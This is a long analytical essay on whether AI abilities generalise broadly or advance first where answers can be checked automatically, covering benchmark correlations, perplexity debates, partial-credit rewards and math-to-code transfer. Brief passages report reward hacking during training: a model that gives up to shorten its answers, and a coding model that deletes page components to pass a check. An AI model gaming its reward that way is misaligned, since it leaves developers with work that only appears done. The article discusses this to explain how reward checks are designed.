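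Burnham thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised data and practice environments may be stronger evidence for a contingent world, since companies wouldn't buy so much of either if other abilities improved without them. But Burnham acknowledges that companies might buy them even if reinforcement learning generalises very well. Amodei replied to Patel that Anthropic buys varied tasks to get generalisation.

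### Release dates, size and money

Much of these correlations could come from putting old and new models in one table. Recent models are better than models from 2020 at nearly everything, so almost any two tests will rank them similarly if the table covers enough years. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time horizons, which cover models from a 2019 version of GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. A benchmark with results only for models from the past year would leave more room for rankings to differ. Epoch AI's comparisons also rest on few models, and some pairs of tests share as few as five.

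To try to remove the effect of time, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71 and the first component's share from 90% to 77%. So release dates explain some of the pattern, but a model that was good for its time on one test was usually good for its time on the others.

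Differences in model size could produce the same effect. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined 4,395 openly available models on 19 multiple-choice tasks. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. After Kearns subtracted the scores that each model's size would predict, the average fell to 0.48, and a few pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor in earlier studies partly reflected model size.

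Kearns's result is a problem for the narrow claim that the factor measures some kind of intelligence distinct from scale. Supporters of the general-capability view mostly make a broader claim, that a developer who trains larger models gets abilities that rise together. That claim still holds if larger models are better at almost everything because they are larger.

Neither correction removes the effect of money. A rich company can train a larger model and pay for more practice at every skill than a poor one can. This would keep scores correlated among models of the same age, even in a fully contingent world. Companies rarely publish what they spend on each skill, so outsiders can't correct for it.

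Krakauer goes further and argues that the general factor has weakened as models have specialised. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. The later group had only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is far too few to establish a trend. When he added models one at a time to a single table, the first component's share stayed above 90% throughout.

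He also reports that once he removed the first component from the scores on five benchmarks, the remaining correlations were mostly negative, with an average of −0.24. He interprets this as specialisation that the general factor had hidden. But if five tests have equal weights in the first component and equal variance left over, the remaining correlations must average −0.25, whatever the models are like, and the reported average is close to that. Two positive correlations are more interesting, +0.59 between hard mathematics and graduate-level science and +0.53 between school arithmetic and short programs. If these hold up in larger samples, writing short programs has more in common with careful step-by-step execution than with hard reasoning.

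### Whether general tests predict agents

Most of the tests in these studies require one answer at a time, so a model could do well on them and still be a poor agent. Two studies have examined whether doing well on such tests goes with being a good agent, and their results appear to contradict each other.

*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the scores of about a dozen pretrained models on general knowledge, short programs and mathematics predicted how their post-trained versions did on agent benchmarks. Mostly they didn't, and most correlations were negative. Six models with nearly the same score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, differed by 30 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on real software repairs. GLM-4.5 scored below 80% on school mathematics but did about as well on software repairs as two models that scored above 92% on the mathematics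 test.

Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) found in *PACE* that cheap questions can predict agent scores quite well. They used nearly 60,000 questions from 19 ordinary benchmarks and 14 finished models. For each agent benchmark, they chose the 100 questions that looked most informative, partly by how closely the answers tracked the agent scores, and fitted a formula to predict the scores from the answers. They repeated this 14 times, each time leaving out a different model and predicting its score. Averaged over four agent benchmarks, the predictions were off by 3.8 percentage points and the rank correlation was 0.81. The questions cost less than a hundredth as much to run as the agent tests.

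These results may differ because the studies used different methods. Qin and colleagues used whole benchmarks on which most models scored between 80% and 90%, so the scores varied too little to predict much. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, around 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. A two-point difference between strong models could easily be noise. Qin and colleagues also measured general scores before post-training and agent scores after it, so differences in post-training could hide a real relationship. Song and colleagues, by contrast, tested finished models and picked the questions that separated them best.

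The PACE result also warrants caution. Several of the 14 models were close relatives, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, so the data used to fit the formula often included a close relative of the model it was predicting. The formula was worst at ranking models on SWE-bench Verified, with a correlation of 0.67, even though its average error there was only 2.1 points. This suggests that the models' scores were close together, which makes a small error easy to achieve. Song and colleagues expect larger errors for models unlike the ones they used.

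Of the 100 questions chosen to predict scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software from written reports, 65 involved images. Visual puzzles may predict software repair because both depend on the same general ability (a deep world), or because companies that can afford to make a model good at images can also afford to make it good at code (a contingent world). Either way, the questions are useful for choosing a model, but they don't show that training on visual puzzles would make a model better at programming.

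Qin and colleagues did find signs of an ability specific to agents. A few models, such as GLM-4.5, did well across several agent benchmarks, including software tasks and simulated customer service. The researchers also turned records of successful agent work into short questions, and how well pretrained models answered them correlated strongly with how well the finished models later repaired software. They found large gaps between models of similar size and design, which they attribute mainly to whether the pretraining data included material suited to agents. If they are right, general ability may account for part of a model's performance as an agent, and the rest may depend on practice at working in steps.

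### Unfamiliar tasks

Burnham suggests finding an unusual task that developers have not trained for and checking whether scores on it follow general capability, which might help separate the two worlds. This is hard because outsiders don't know what a model was trained on. People also tend to notice new benchmarks when the best models fail them, which biases the selection towards odd results.

Haznitrama and colleagues tried something similar with three tests that psychologists use on people. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, which favours the deep world. But one part, a set of visual pattern puzzles, barely correlated with that average (0.09) and correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another test built from visual patterns. The ARC-AGI-2 comparison involved only six models, so it is only weak evidence that abstract visual reasoning may be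 partly separate from other abilities.

According to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the ARC tests aim to measure generalisation to novel problems instead of memory. The post took models' low scores as clear evidence that they were far from human-level general intelligence. The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, puts the model in small interactive environments where it has to work out the rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the best AI models scored under 1%.

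By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, he reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. In about eight months, both companies' models went from solving almost none of the test to solving most of it.

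This is probably the best benchmark evidence for the general-capability view, since the designers tried hard to make preparation useless. It isn't decisive, because once a test is famous, developers can build similar environments and train on them. A program can score the results, and according to the verifiable-first view, that is where progress should be fast. The gap of almost 30 points between Astra's two results also shows how much depends on the software around the model. The model needed a setup that suited it to reach 100%, so that score alone doesn't show that it can handle any unfamiliar environment.

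### Whether predicting text measures ability

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic publicly debated whether general ability can be measured more simply than with a collection of benchmarks. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed using how well a model predicts text after pretraining. He argued that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. His view is close to Burnham's deep world, but adds that developers can measure the underlying ability directly. Pachocki wanted AI companies to use the measure to set shared limits on how capable their models become before safety research catches up.

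A developer computes the loss by giving the model text it has not seen, recording the probability it assigned to each next fragment, and averaging the negative logarithms of these probabilities. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and a perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when its models began to solve open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1, which looks like a small change given how much more the later models could do.

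OpenAI measures perplexity on its own unpublished code. Using code to measure general intelligence makes sense if abilities rise together, because almost any rich body of text would then work. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) called perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss figures and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. He also argued that companies could game the measure, and that limits based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The companies' figures also aren't comparable, because each company uses its own private code.

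Two of OpenAI's older models illustrate Kaplan's main objection. The Rupture Brief reports from his figures that GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, had almost the same loss, about 0.904. On Anthropic's internal capability index, GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. Anyone who looked only at text prediction would have thought the two models equally capable. (Anthropic adapted this index from Epoch AI's but uses mostly internal benchmarks, according to an online reference page titled *Epoch AI*, so the scores don't match Epoch AI's public ones.)

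Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how common this is, using open-weight reasoning models. Among models with equal perplexity before post-training, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about 52% as fast as they did for the best open models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. So about half of the progress came from outside pretraining. Ivanov isn't sure the same holds for the leading companies' private models. The estimate barely changed when he measured perplexity on code, web text or a mixture, which suggests that at least models' abilities to predict different kinds of text improve together.

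Kaplan's objection is therefore compatible with abilities rising together. If reinforcement learning generalises as Amodei expects, it could raise a model's general ability without changing its loss, and o1's higher index score is what one would expect. But a single score can't show whether o1 improved evenly or mostly at the mathematics and code that reasoning models are trained on most.

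## The case for starting where answers can be checked

People who expect progress to come first in checkable work argue that grading it is easy to scale, because a program that can mark ten answers can mark a million almost as easily.

### What a cheap check makes possible

A company that can check answers easily can keep training the same model with more computing power. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its gains came from post-training and from using more computing power for reinforcement learning.

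Quick checks are also useful after training. Suppose a model solves a certain problem on one attempt in 20. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. A developer with a program that recognizes correct answers will therefore almost always find one. Without such a program, the developer has 100 answers, about 95 of them wrong, and no quick way to find the correct ones.

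Toner adds that checkable domains are often where AI can most feasibly go far beyond people. A model that learns by predicting human writing tends towards human performance. AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself, so its training did not tie it to that level.

Toner thinks reasoning models work well on tasks where answers are easy to check. When the first of these models came out, many people said they worked well on questions with a definite right answer, but such answers can be hard to check. For example, it takes a laboratory experiment to find out whether a particular series of reactions will produce a certain chemical. A poem that has to meet a list of constraints has no single right answer, yet anyone can quickly check whether it meets them. Developers could train a model to write such poems much more easily than to design chemical reactions.

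In the poem example, however, a program can count the lines and look for the required words, but it can't check whether the poem is good. A developer who trains on these constraints will get poems that meet them but may not be good.

### Verifier's law

In July 2025, the AI researcher Jason Wei generalized this idea in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind Instagram, but anybody can quickly see whether the website works. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as long to check as to do. Some are harder to check than to do. Anyone can invent a diet of bison and broccoli, but learning whether it is healthy would take years.

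People can make answers easier to check by doing some work in advance. An answer key makes marking a mathematics contest trivial, and a thorough set of tests lets people see whether a program works without reading it line by line.

Wei's "verifier's law" states that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. It adds that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. By "verifiable" Wei means five things:

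1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. A developer can check many solutions at once.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions to the same problem by how good they are.

Finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size meets all five conditions. Google's AlphaEvolve solves problems like this with a sophisticated form of guess and check. Its solution to one problem may be useless for any other, but Wei points out that this doesn't matter when the problem is unsolved and valuable, because one solution is enough.

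Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to check. But he also says that a hard-to-check benchmark would be unlikely to become popular. If so, there are too few of them to estimate from this record how much slower progress on them has been. "Law" is also too strong a word for Wei's claim, which asserts proportionality but gives no way to measure verifiability.

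### Practice, and what makes it possible

Andrej Karpathy made a similar argument later that year in *Verifiability*. In the 1980s, he writes, the best predictor of whether computers would take over a job was whether somebody could write down the procedure, as with typing or bookkeeping. Now the best predictor is whether an AI can practise the job. For that, a developer must be able to restart the task, run many attempts and reward each one automatically. Skills an AI can't practise have to come from weaker methods such as imitation, or from generalisation, about which Karpathy writes "fingers crossed". He thinks this is why AI has progressed rapidly on puzzles that have correct answers and more slowly on creative or strategic work.

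In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach reports that Karpathy believes AI will eventually automate everything and that verifiability mainly sets the order. Karpathy's evidence includes the jump in chess ability between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which he attributes to what OpenAI chose to train on. That example fits a slightly different theory, in which models become good at whatever companies focus on. The two theories are hard to separate because companies have focused so much on tasks that are easy to check, but they predict different results for contract review. Spending more on contract data should help straight away if companies' focus is what matters, but it won't do much until somebody builds a grader if verifiability is what matters.

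In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Patel asks why models have improved so much more slowly at using a computer than at coding. Computer use is easy to check, since an order either went through or it didn't. He mentions that good visual training data is scarce and that an hour of video takes up about a million tokens. But he thinks people underrate another cause, that a task has to be "grindable" as well as verifiable. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project and have them all try to add the same feature. The developer can't send a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them.

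Developers can get around this by building copies of Gmail, Slack and other common applications. Building them took a lot of labour when Patel was writing, but he expects much faster progress once coding agents can build accurate copies themselves. Coding ability would then help with other work even if none of the model's coding skills transferred. Patel sees no similar solution for winning a court case, an election or a new market, because nobody can run these a thousand times from the same starting point and the result may take years to arrive.

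### Partial credit

A combination lock shows why Wei wants a check that ranks solutions. Anyone can test a combination in a second, but a wrong one gives no hint of how close it was. Pass-or-fail rewards cause the same difficulty on hard tasks, since a group of attempts that all fail (or all pass) teaches the model nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance that a group of eight gives no signal is

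q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸

If a model succeeds at a task 10% of the time, there is a 43% chance that eight independent attempts will all fail, leaving it no success to learn from. The chance rises to 66% at a success rate of 5% and 92% at 1%. So the model learns the least from the tasks it most needs to improve on.

*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* describes a way to recover much of the lost signal. Surge AI researchers trained a coding model on 1,700 tasks and set the reward to the fraction of requested checks that an attempt passed. On the 1,000 tasks that involved changing existing software, an attempt earned zero if it broke anything that had worked before.

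Suppose a task has 12 checks and the model makes eight attempts, none of which fully succeeds:

| Attempts | Checks passed | Broke something | Pass-or-fail reward | Partial-credit reward | Advantage with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 of 12 | No | 0 | 0.25 | −0.45 |
| 2 | 6 of 12 | No | 0 | 0.50 | +0.45 |
| 2 | 9 of 12 | No | 0 | 0.75 | +1.34 |
| 2 | 12 of 12 | Yes | 0 | 0 | −1.34 |

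The model would learn nothing from these attempts with a pass-or-fail reward, but with partial credit it learns to prefer the careful attempts that got furthest. The rule about breaking things is essential, because without it the two destructive attempts would have earned the highest reward. This is a realistic worry. In one test, the model had to stop web pages from shifting as they loaded while keeping everything on them visible. Before the training, it stopped the shifting partly by deleting two components.

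Partial credit suited this model because most of its failures were near misses. Before training, its median failed attempt on a benchmark that asks for new software features passed 86% of the tests for the feature. One attempt was almost entirely correct but failed 16 of 137 tests because it put two functions in the wrong place. The researchers trained only one model, so their results don't show how much of its improvement came from partial credit.

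Partial credit also requires somebody to write many separate checks for each task, which Surge AI paid experts to do. With automatic grading, a company doesn't need people to mark the attempts, but it still needs people to write the tasks and checks.

### The mathematics of 2026

The strongest evidence for this view comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture about a function that encodes the prime numbers limits how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. There was no paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). Alpöge released the proof only as code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The next day, two organisations that support Lean and its library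 of mathematics endorsed the proof, according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026).

This proof is a very good example of work that is easier to check than to do. Reading its 17 million lines at one line per second, without sleeping, would take a person more than six months. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), says that one independent checking program accepted the whole proof in 27 minutes and 42 seconds, and another took 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

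People still had to check that the code proved the right theorem. Lean checks only the reasoning, so it will accept a valid proof of a wrongly stated theorem. Fortunately, Alpöge used a statement of the hypothesis that was already in Lean's shared library, where many experts had examined it.

A few months earlier, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had presented ten results from an internal version of its next major model. The model proved that non-sofic groups exist, which settled a central question in group theory. It also disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture, which held that certain groups are uniquely determined by algebras built from them. OpenAI estimated that finding the solutions cost about $2,000 in tokens. The results came with Lean proofs, and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that checking the translation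 into Lean requires reading 12 statements instead of 249 pages.

The blogger Simon Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems its model tried and failed to solve. The omission matters a lot to forecasters, who want to know the success rate, but less to mathematicians, who can easily discard the failures if they have a reliable checker.

These results leave little doubt that AI can do extraordinary work where answers are easy to check, but how much the checking contributed is less clear. No company could have trained a model directly on the Riemann hypothesis, since every attempt would have failed and the model would have learned nothing. Whatever Claude contributed must have come from training on other, easier work. Lean also seems to have played little part in the search for OpenAI's proofs. The model found the arguments, people used the same model to write them up,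 and the model then translated them into Lean. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

So easy checking probably mattered most in training these models on simpler mathematics, and then in convincing everyone that the proofs were right. To find the ideas, the models had to apply skills learned on problems with known answers to problems nobody had solved. That is generalisation, although within one subject, so supporters of the general-capability view can fairly claim some of the evidence.

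People are also more likely to notice successes that can be checked quickly. If a model had come up with an equally deep idea about business strategy in the same week, nobody could have confirmed it by the next day. We should therefore expect the most famous successes to be in checkable fields even if models were just as good at everything else.

### Amodei's split

Amodei expects broad generalisation, but he too separates work that can be checked from work that can't. In his February interview with Patel, he gave a 90% chance that within ten years AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center". He reserved about 5% for disruptions such as an invasion of Taiwan, and another 5% for doubt about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR or writing a novel. He was much more confident about coding, which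 he expected models to handle end to end within one or two years.

Patel replied that this emphasis on verification suggested Amodei didn't really believe the models generalise. People, he said, become good at things both with and without a clear reward. Amodei answered that he was almost sure about the unverifiable tasks because he could already see models generalising substantially to them from verifiable ones. He worried that models might master every verifiable task and carry over many of their skills, but still have some gaps.

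Patel then asked whether models in that scenario could even automate software engineering, since part of an engineer's job may be to write long memos about where a product should go. Amodei thought such memos were part of running a company, but he agreed that engineers write design documents, which no set of tests can grade.

Amodei's 5% is his estimate of the chance that generalisation falls short. It doesn't measure how much would be missing if it did, and he offered no measurements. Patel's later counterevidence isn't strong either. In June he cited another remark of Amodei's, that models trained on short texts may do worse on long ones, and took it as a hint that practice on short tasks doesn't prepare a model for long tasks. Patel admits that he may be reading too much into the remark, and how much text a model can handle is different from how long it can work sensibly on a job.

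### Making more work checkable

Developers who put verifiers first can also try to make more work checkable, so they don't have to rely on generalisation. The simplest way is to have another AI model grade the result. A model judge can evaluate almost anything, even tasks it can't do itself. Toner compares this to recognising a good logo without being able to design one. But the judge's grades may not match what the developer cares about, such as a correct chemical synthesis or a sound legal analysis, and the only way to find out is to try it on each kind of problem.

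A rubric makes the judge's job easier by splitting it up. Experts write a list of criteria, and the reward is the fraction that the work satisfies. A rubric for the contract review might ask whether the recommendation:

- gives the renewal date and notice period of every contract
- puts all the prices on an annual basis
- counts automated accounts as well as human logins
- names any critical system that depends on a tool it proposes to cancel

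A judge is much more likely to get each of these right than to grade the whole recommendation correctly. The rubric will still miss anything its writers didn't think of.

Simulated workplaces help when checking an agent's work depends on facts that a real company would learn too late. A developer can invent a company, with its own contracts, workbooks and messages, in which payroll depends on a tool that hardly anyone opens. The developer then knows that cancelling the tool is a mistake, and a program can check whether the agent cancelled it. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer* cites earlier work by Surge AI in which training on a simulated business also improved success rates on unfamiliar tasks.

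Some researchers have tried to do without a separate grader altogether. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, start from questions with known reference answers and use the model's own probabilities as the reward:

1. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer.
2. The training software replaces that answer with the reference answer.
3. The software looks up the probability that the model gives to each token of the reference answer after that reasoning, and takes the average.
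4. It subtracts the average that the model gives to the same answer without any reasoning. If the result is negative, the reward is zero.

Suppose the model gives the reference answer an average probability of 0.40 without reasoning and 0.75 with it. The reward is the increase, 0.35. If the reasoning had lowered the average to 0.30, the reward would have been zero. Subtracting the probability without reasoning keeps the model from earning a high reward just because an answer was easy to guess.

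Averaging in the third step also makes the reward more stable. If the three tokens in one answer have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, and those in another have 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9, the averages are close, at 0.54 and 0.55. The more traditional measure, the cube root of the product, gives 0.18 and 0.32, so one unlikely synonym could nearly halve the reward.

Yu and colleagues used RLPR to train a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 77,000 questions outside mathematics. Its average score on seven reasoning benchmarks rose from 40.9 to 53.6. Ordinary RLVR with a rule-based checker reached 52.6, and a method with a specially trained verifier model reached 52.0. These differences are small, so RLPR's main advantage is that it doesn't need a separate checker for each subject. But it still needs a reference answer, and it gives little credit to a good answer that differs from the reference. It would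 suit an accounting exam better than a recommendation about which contracts to cancel, where two sensible managers might disagree.

### When the check goes wrong

Reinforcement learning encourages whatever earns the reward, even if the developer wanted something else. Reflection ran into this when it penalised long answers, because a model can shorten its answers most quickly by giving up. When a check doesn't match the developer's aim, the mismatch usually starts with the person who wrote the check. The blogger Alperen Keles points out that tests cover only the facts somebody chose to state, and doubts that two people would write the same tests for the same system.

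Surge AI's tasks let the agent read the specification but hid the new feature's tests, so it couldn't write code that handled only those cases. Even proof checkers need precautions. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had warned that somebody could make a false proof look valid by hiding an altered definition or an extra axiom in a huge amount of code. 凤凰网 reports that the people checking the Riemann proof guarded against this by restating the hypothesis in a separate file and using two independent tools to compare it with what Alpöge had proved.

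Errors in checking also do more damage as tasks get harder. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and a model judge approves every correct answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. The judge would approve about ten wrong answers for every correct one, so training on the approved attempts would mostly teach the model to produce wrong answers that the judge accepts. If the model solved the problem half the time, about 99% of the answers the same judge approved would be correct.

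Lean almost never accepts a false proof, so mathematicians can use it to find one correct proof among a vast number of failed attempts. This seems a good reason to doubt that model judges will soon do for law or business strategy what Lean has done for mathematics. Model judges may still be very useful for ordinary work in those fields, where models already succeed fairly often.

### Whether a real learner would need all this

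Patel and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, object to building training tasks at all. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes a dinner where a biologist talked about looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that a model could easily be trained for it. Patel thinks this reply misses what makes people valuable. Every laboratory prepares its slides differently, and nobody wants to build a new training pipeline for each small task that a human worker could just pick up.

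He also quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compares today's methods to expert systems. Companies once paid specialists to turn their thinking into rules for those systems, and now pay them to write examples and build practice tasks for models. Millidge takes the need for so much expert effort as a sign that the models still lack the core of learning.

One reply is that teaching a model Excel once is more efficient than having it relearn Excel at every company. Patel accepts this for common tools, but he thinks most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one company, and that models have no good way of picking it up. Another reply is that if Amodei is right that varied tasks produce general skills, an AI developer has to build far fewer tasks than the number of jobs its models can do.

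Sutton has a more fundamental objection. In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Patel asked why developers couldn't extend their success with mathematics to other fields. Sutton answered that mathematics is different because it consists of working out the consequences of assumptions, much like planning. An agent can learn the consequences of actions in the physical world only by observing them. He objects to starting from imitation of people and then relying on people to supply what comes next, not to the use of rewards, which are central to his own work.

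In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton and Javed, his former student, extend this argument to simulators. When the interviewer mentioned self-driving cars that had learned largely in simulation, Javed asked how many engineers it had taken to build the simulation and keep correcting it against real roads. He thinks agents should build their own simulators from experience and correct them as they go. Sutton adds that the world, which includes what other people are thinking, is so complex that any simulation captures only a tiny part of it.

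Companies could still automate a great deal of work by building tasks for it, even if all of this is true. Accounts and contracts vary less than the physical world, and if coding agents can build simulated workplaces cheaply, the number of engineers will matter less. The objection is strongest for work that depends on other people's reactions, such as persuading a vendor to lower a price.

Patel has since found a use for the training tasks. He argues in a June 2026 essay that RLVR produces agents competent enough to start real work, where they could go on learning. After an agent had worked for a week, a user would give it a thumbs up or down. If the work was good, the developer could train the underlying model to make the same predictions without the week's accumulated notes as it made with them. This wouldn't require a program to grade every task, but it would still rely on the user's check,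 and the user may approve a decision that goes wrong months later.

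## Whether training on mathematics and code improves other reasoning

Researchers can test Toner's question about spillover directly by training a model on one subject and testing it on others. The simplest experiments use tasks with one question and one answer. These experiments don't cover agents that use tools over many steps, but they make it much easier to tell what caused an improvement.

### Code in pretraining

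The idea that training on code improves reasoning is older than today's coding agents. Several studies from 2023 and 2024 found that adding code to the pretraining data helped models reason in ordinary language, and one found that the best share of code in that data was about 25%. The usual explanations, listed in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), are that code is logically consistent, builds large structures out of small ones and is less ambiguous than prose.

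Later work supports a modest version of this claim. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) pooled results from existing models and found that they did best on reasoning in ordinary language when code made up 15–25% of the pretraining data. In *The Magic Correlations* (2026), Fan, Paparas and colleagues pretrained small models on nine mixtures of web text, code and reference material, and got more mixed results. More code raised scores on some tests of science and social reasoning, but lowered them on physical reasoning and on some tests of whether one sentence follows from another.

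Variety also seems to matter. In *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025), a model pretrained on a large, diverse set of reasoning examples scored an average of 9 points higher than one pretrained on a smaller, less diverse set. The gains were largest in mathematics, science and code, while scores on common sense and general knowledge changed little.

### Learning from worked answers and learning from rewards

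Huan, Li and colleagues tested whether mathematics training after pretraining improves a model's other abilities in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (July 2025). They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open pretrained model, on about 47,000 mathematics examples in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions, all of which reached the right answer. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and earned a reward when the final answer was correct.

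| Average score on four tests of each kind | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, code, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, instructions, common sense, factual accuracy | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The published table gives 60.0 where this one has 51.0, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

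Most of the improvement in other reasoning came from one planning test. The original model scored 10.7% on it, and both trained models scored over 65%. Training on mathematics probably didn't teach that much planning, so the original model may have been failing to answer in the required format. Without that test, the model trained with reinforcement learning gained 9.5 points, and the model trained by imitation gained less than 1.

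The damage from imitation is harder to explain away. The model's score for following instructions fell from 69.2% to 42.3% after imitation training, but was 70.0% after reinforcement learning.

Huan and colleagues think reinforcement learning does less harm because it changes the model less. They measured the change in three ways:

- **Internal activity.** They reduced the numbers inside the model to two main dimensions and measured how far their centre moved. On mathematics it moved 8.5 units after reinforcement learning and about 20 after imitation.
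- **Probabilities.** They compared the models' predictions using KL divergence, which is zero when two models agree exactly. On a test of following instructions it was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after one version of the imitation training. For scale, a model that moves from 50:50 to 60:40 between two words has a divergence of about 0.02, and one that moves to 86:14 has about 0.28.
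- **Choice of words.** They looked for tokens that the original model would have ranked differently. In an email resigning from a job, there were 14 of these after reinforcement learning and 158 after imitation, including many like "Wait", "Maybe" and "Alternatively". The imitating model had learned to deliberate over mathematics problems and was now deliberating over an email.

The size of the internal shift can't fully explain the difference in results. On the tests in the bottom row of the table, the shift was almost the same after reinforcement learning (36.9) and imitation (38.2), yet one model improved and the other lost more than half of its score.

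Imitation also does less harm if it stops early. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, trained models to make 24 from four playing cards, counting jacks, queens and kings as 10. They then tested the models with those cards worth 11, 12 and 13. Scores under the new rules peaked early in imitation training and then fell, even as scores under the old rules kept rising. Later reinforcement learning recovered some of the loss but rarely beat the early peak. On a set of public tests unrelated to the training, a 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 55.3 at its peak to 51.1 after further imitation, then rose to 54.6 after reinforcement learning.

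More recent work suggests that Huan and colleagues' positive result is less general than it seemed. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used Huan and colleagues' mathematics data to train the same Qwen model and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. Reinforcement learning improved both models at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. Training the models to imitate worked answers harmed Gemma on every test outside mathematics. It harmed Qwen less, probably because another Qwen model had written the answers. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that mathematics training improved performance in code and science only marginally and made larger models worse at logic puzzles.

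So reinforcement learning on mathematics is usually safer than imitation, but a developer can't count on it to improve anything else.

### Mathematics against code

Testing the coding-first view requires separating the effect of training on code from that of training on mathematics. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from one domain (mathematics, code or subjects that depend on knowledge). Training on mathematics improved performance on code more strongly and more consistently than training on code improved performance on mathematics.

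Other experiments also found that training on mathematics helps with code, while training on code does little for mathematics. In *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on programming problems from 37.6% to 44.4%, and a 14-billion-parameter model's from 53.1% to 58.9%. Scores rose on every programming topic, including those that involve little mathematics. Training on code afterwards barely changed the mathematics scores. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) found the same pattern in models trained to choose the best of several answers. One suggested reason is that software tests are less reliable than mathematical answer keys.

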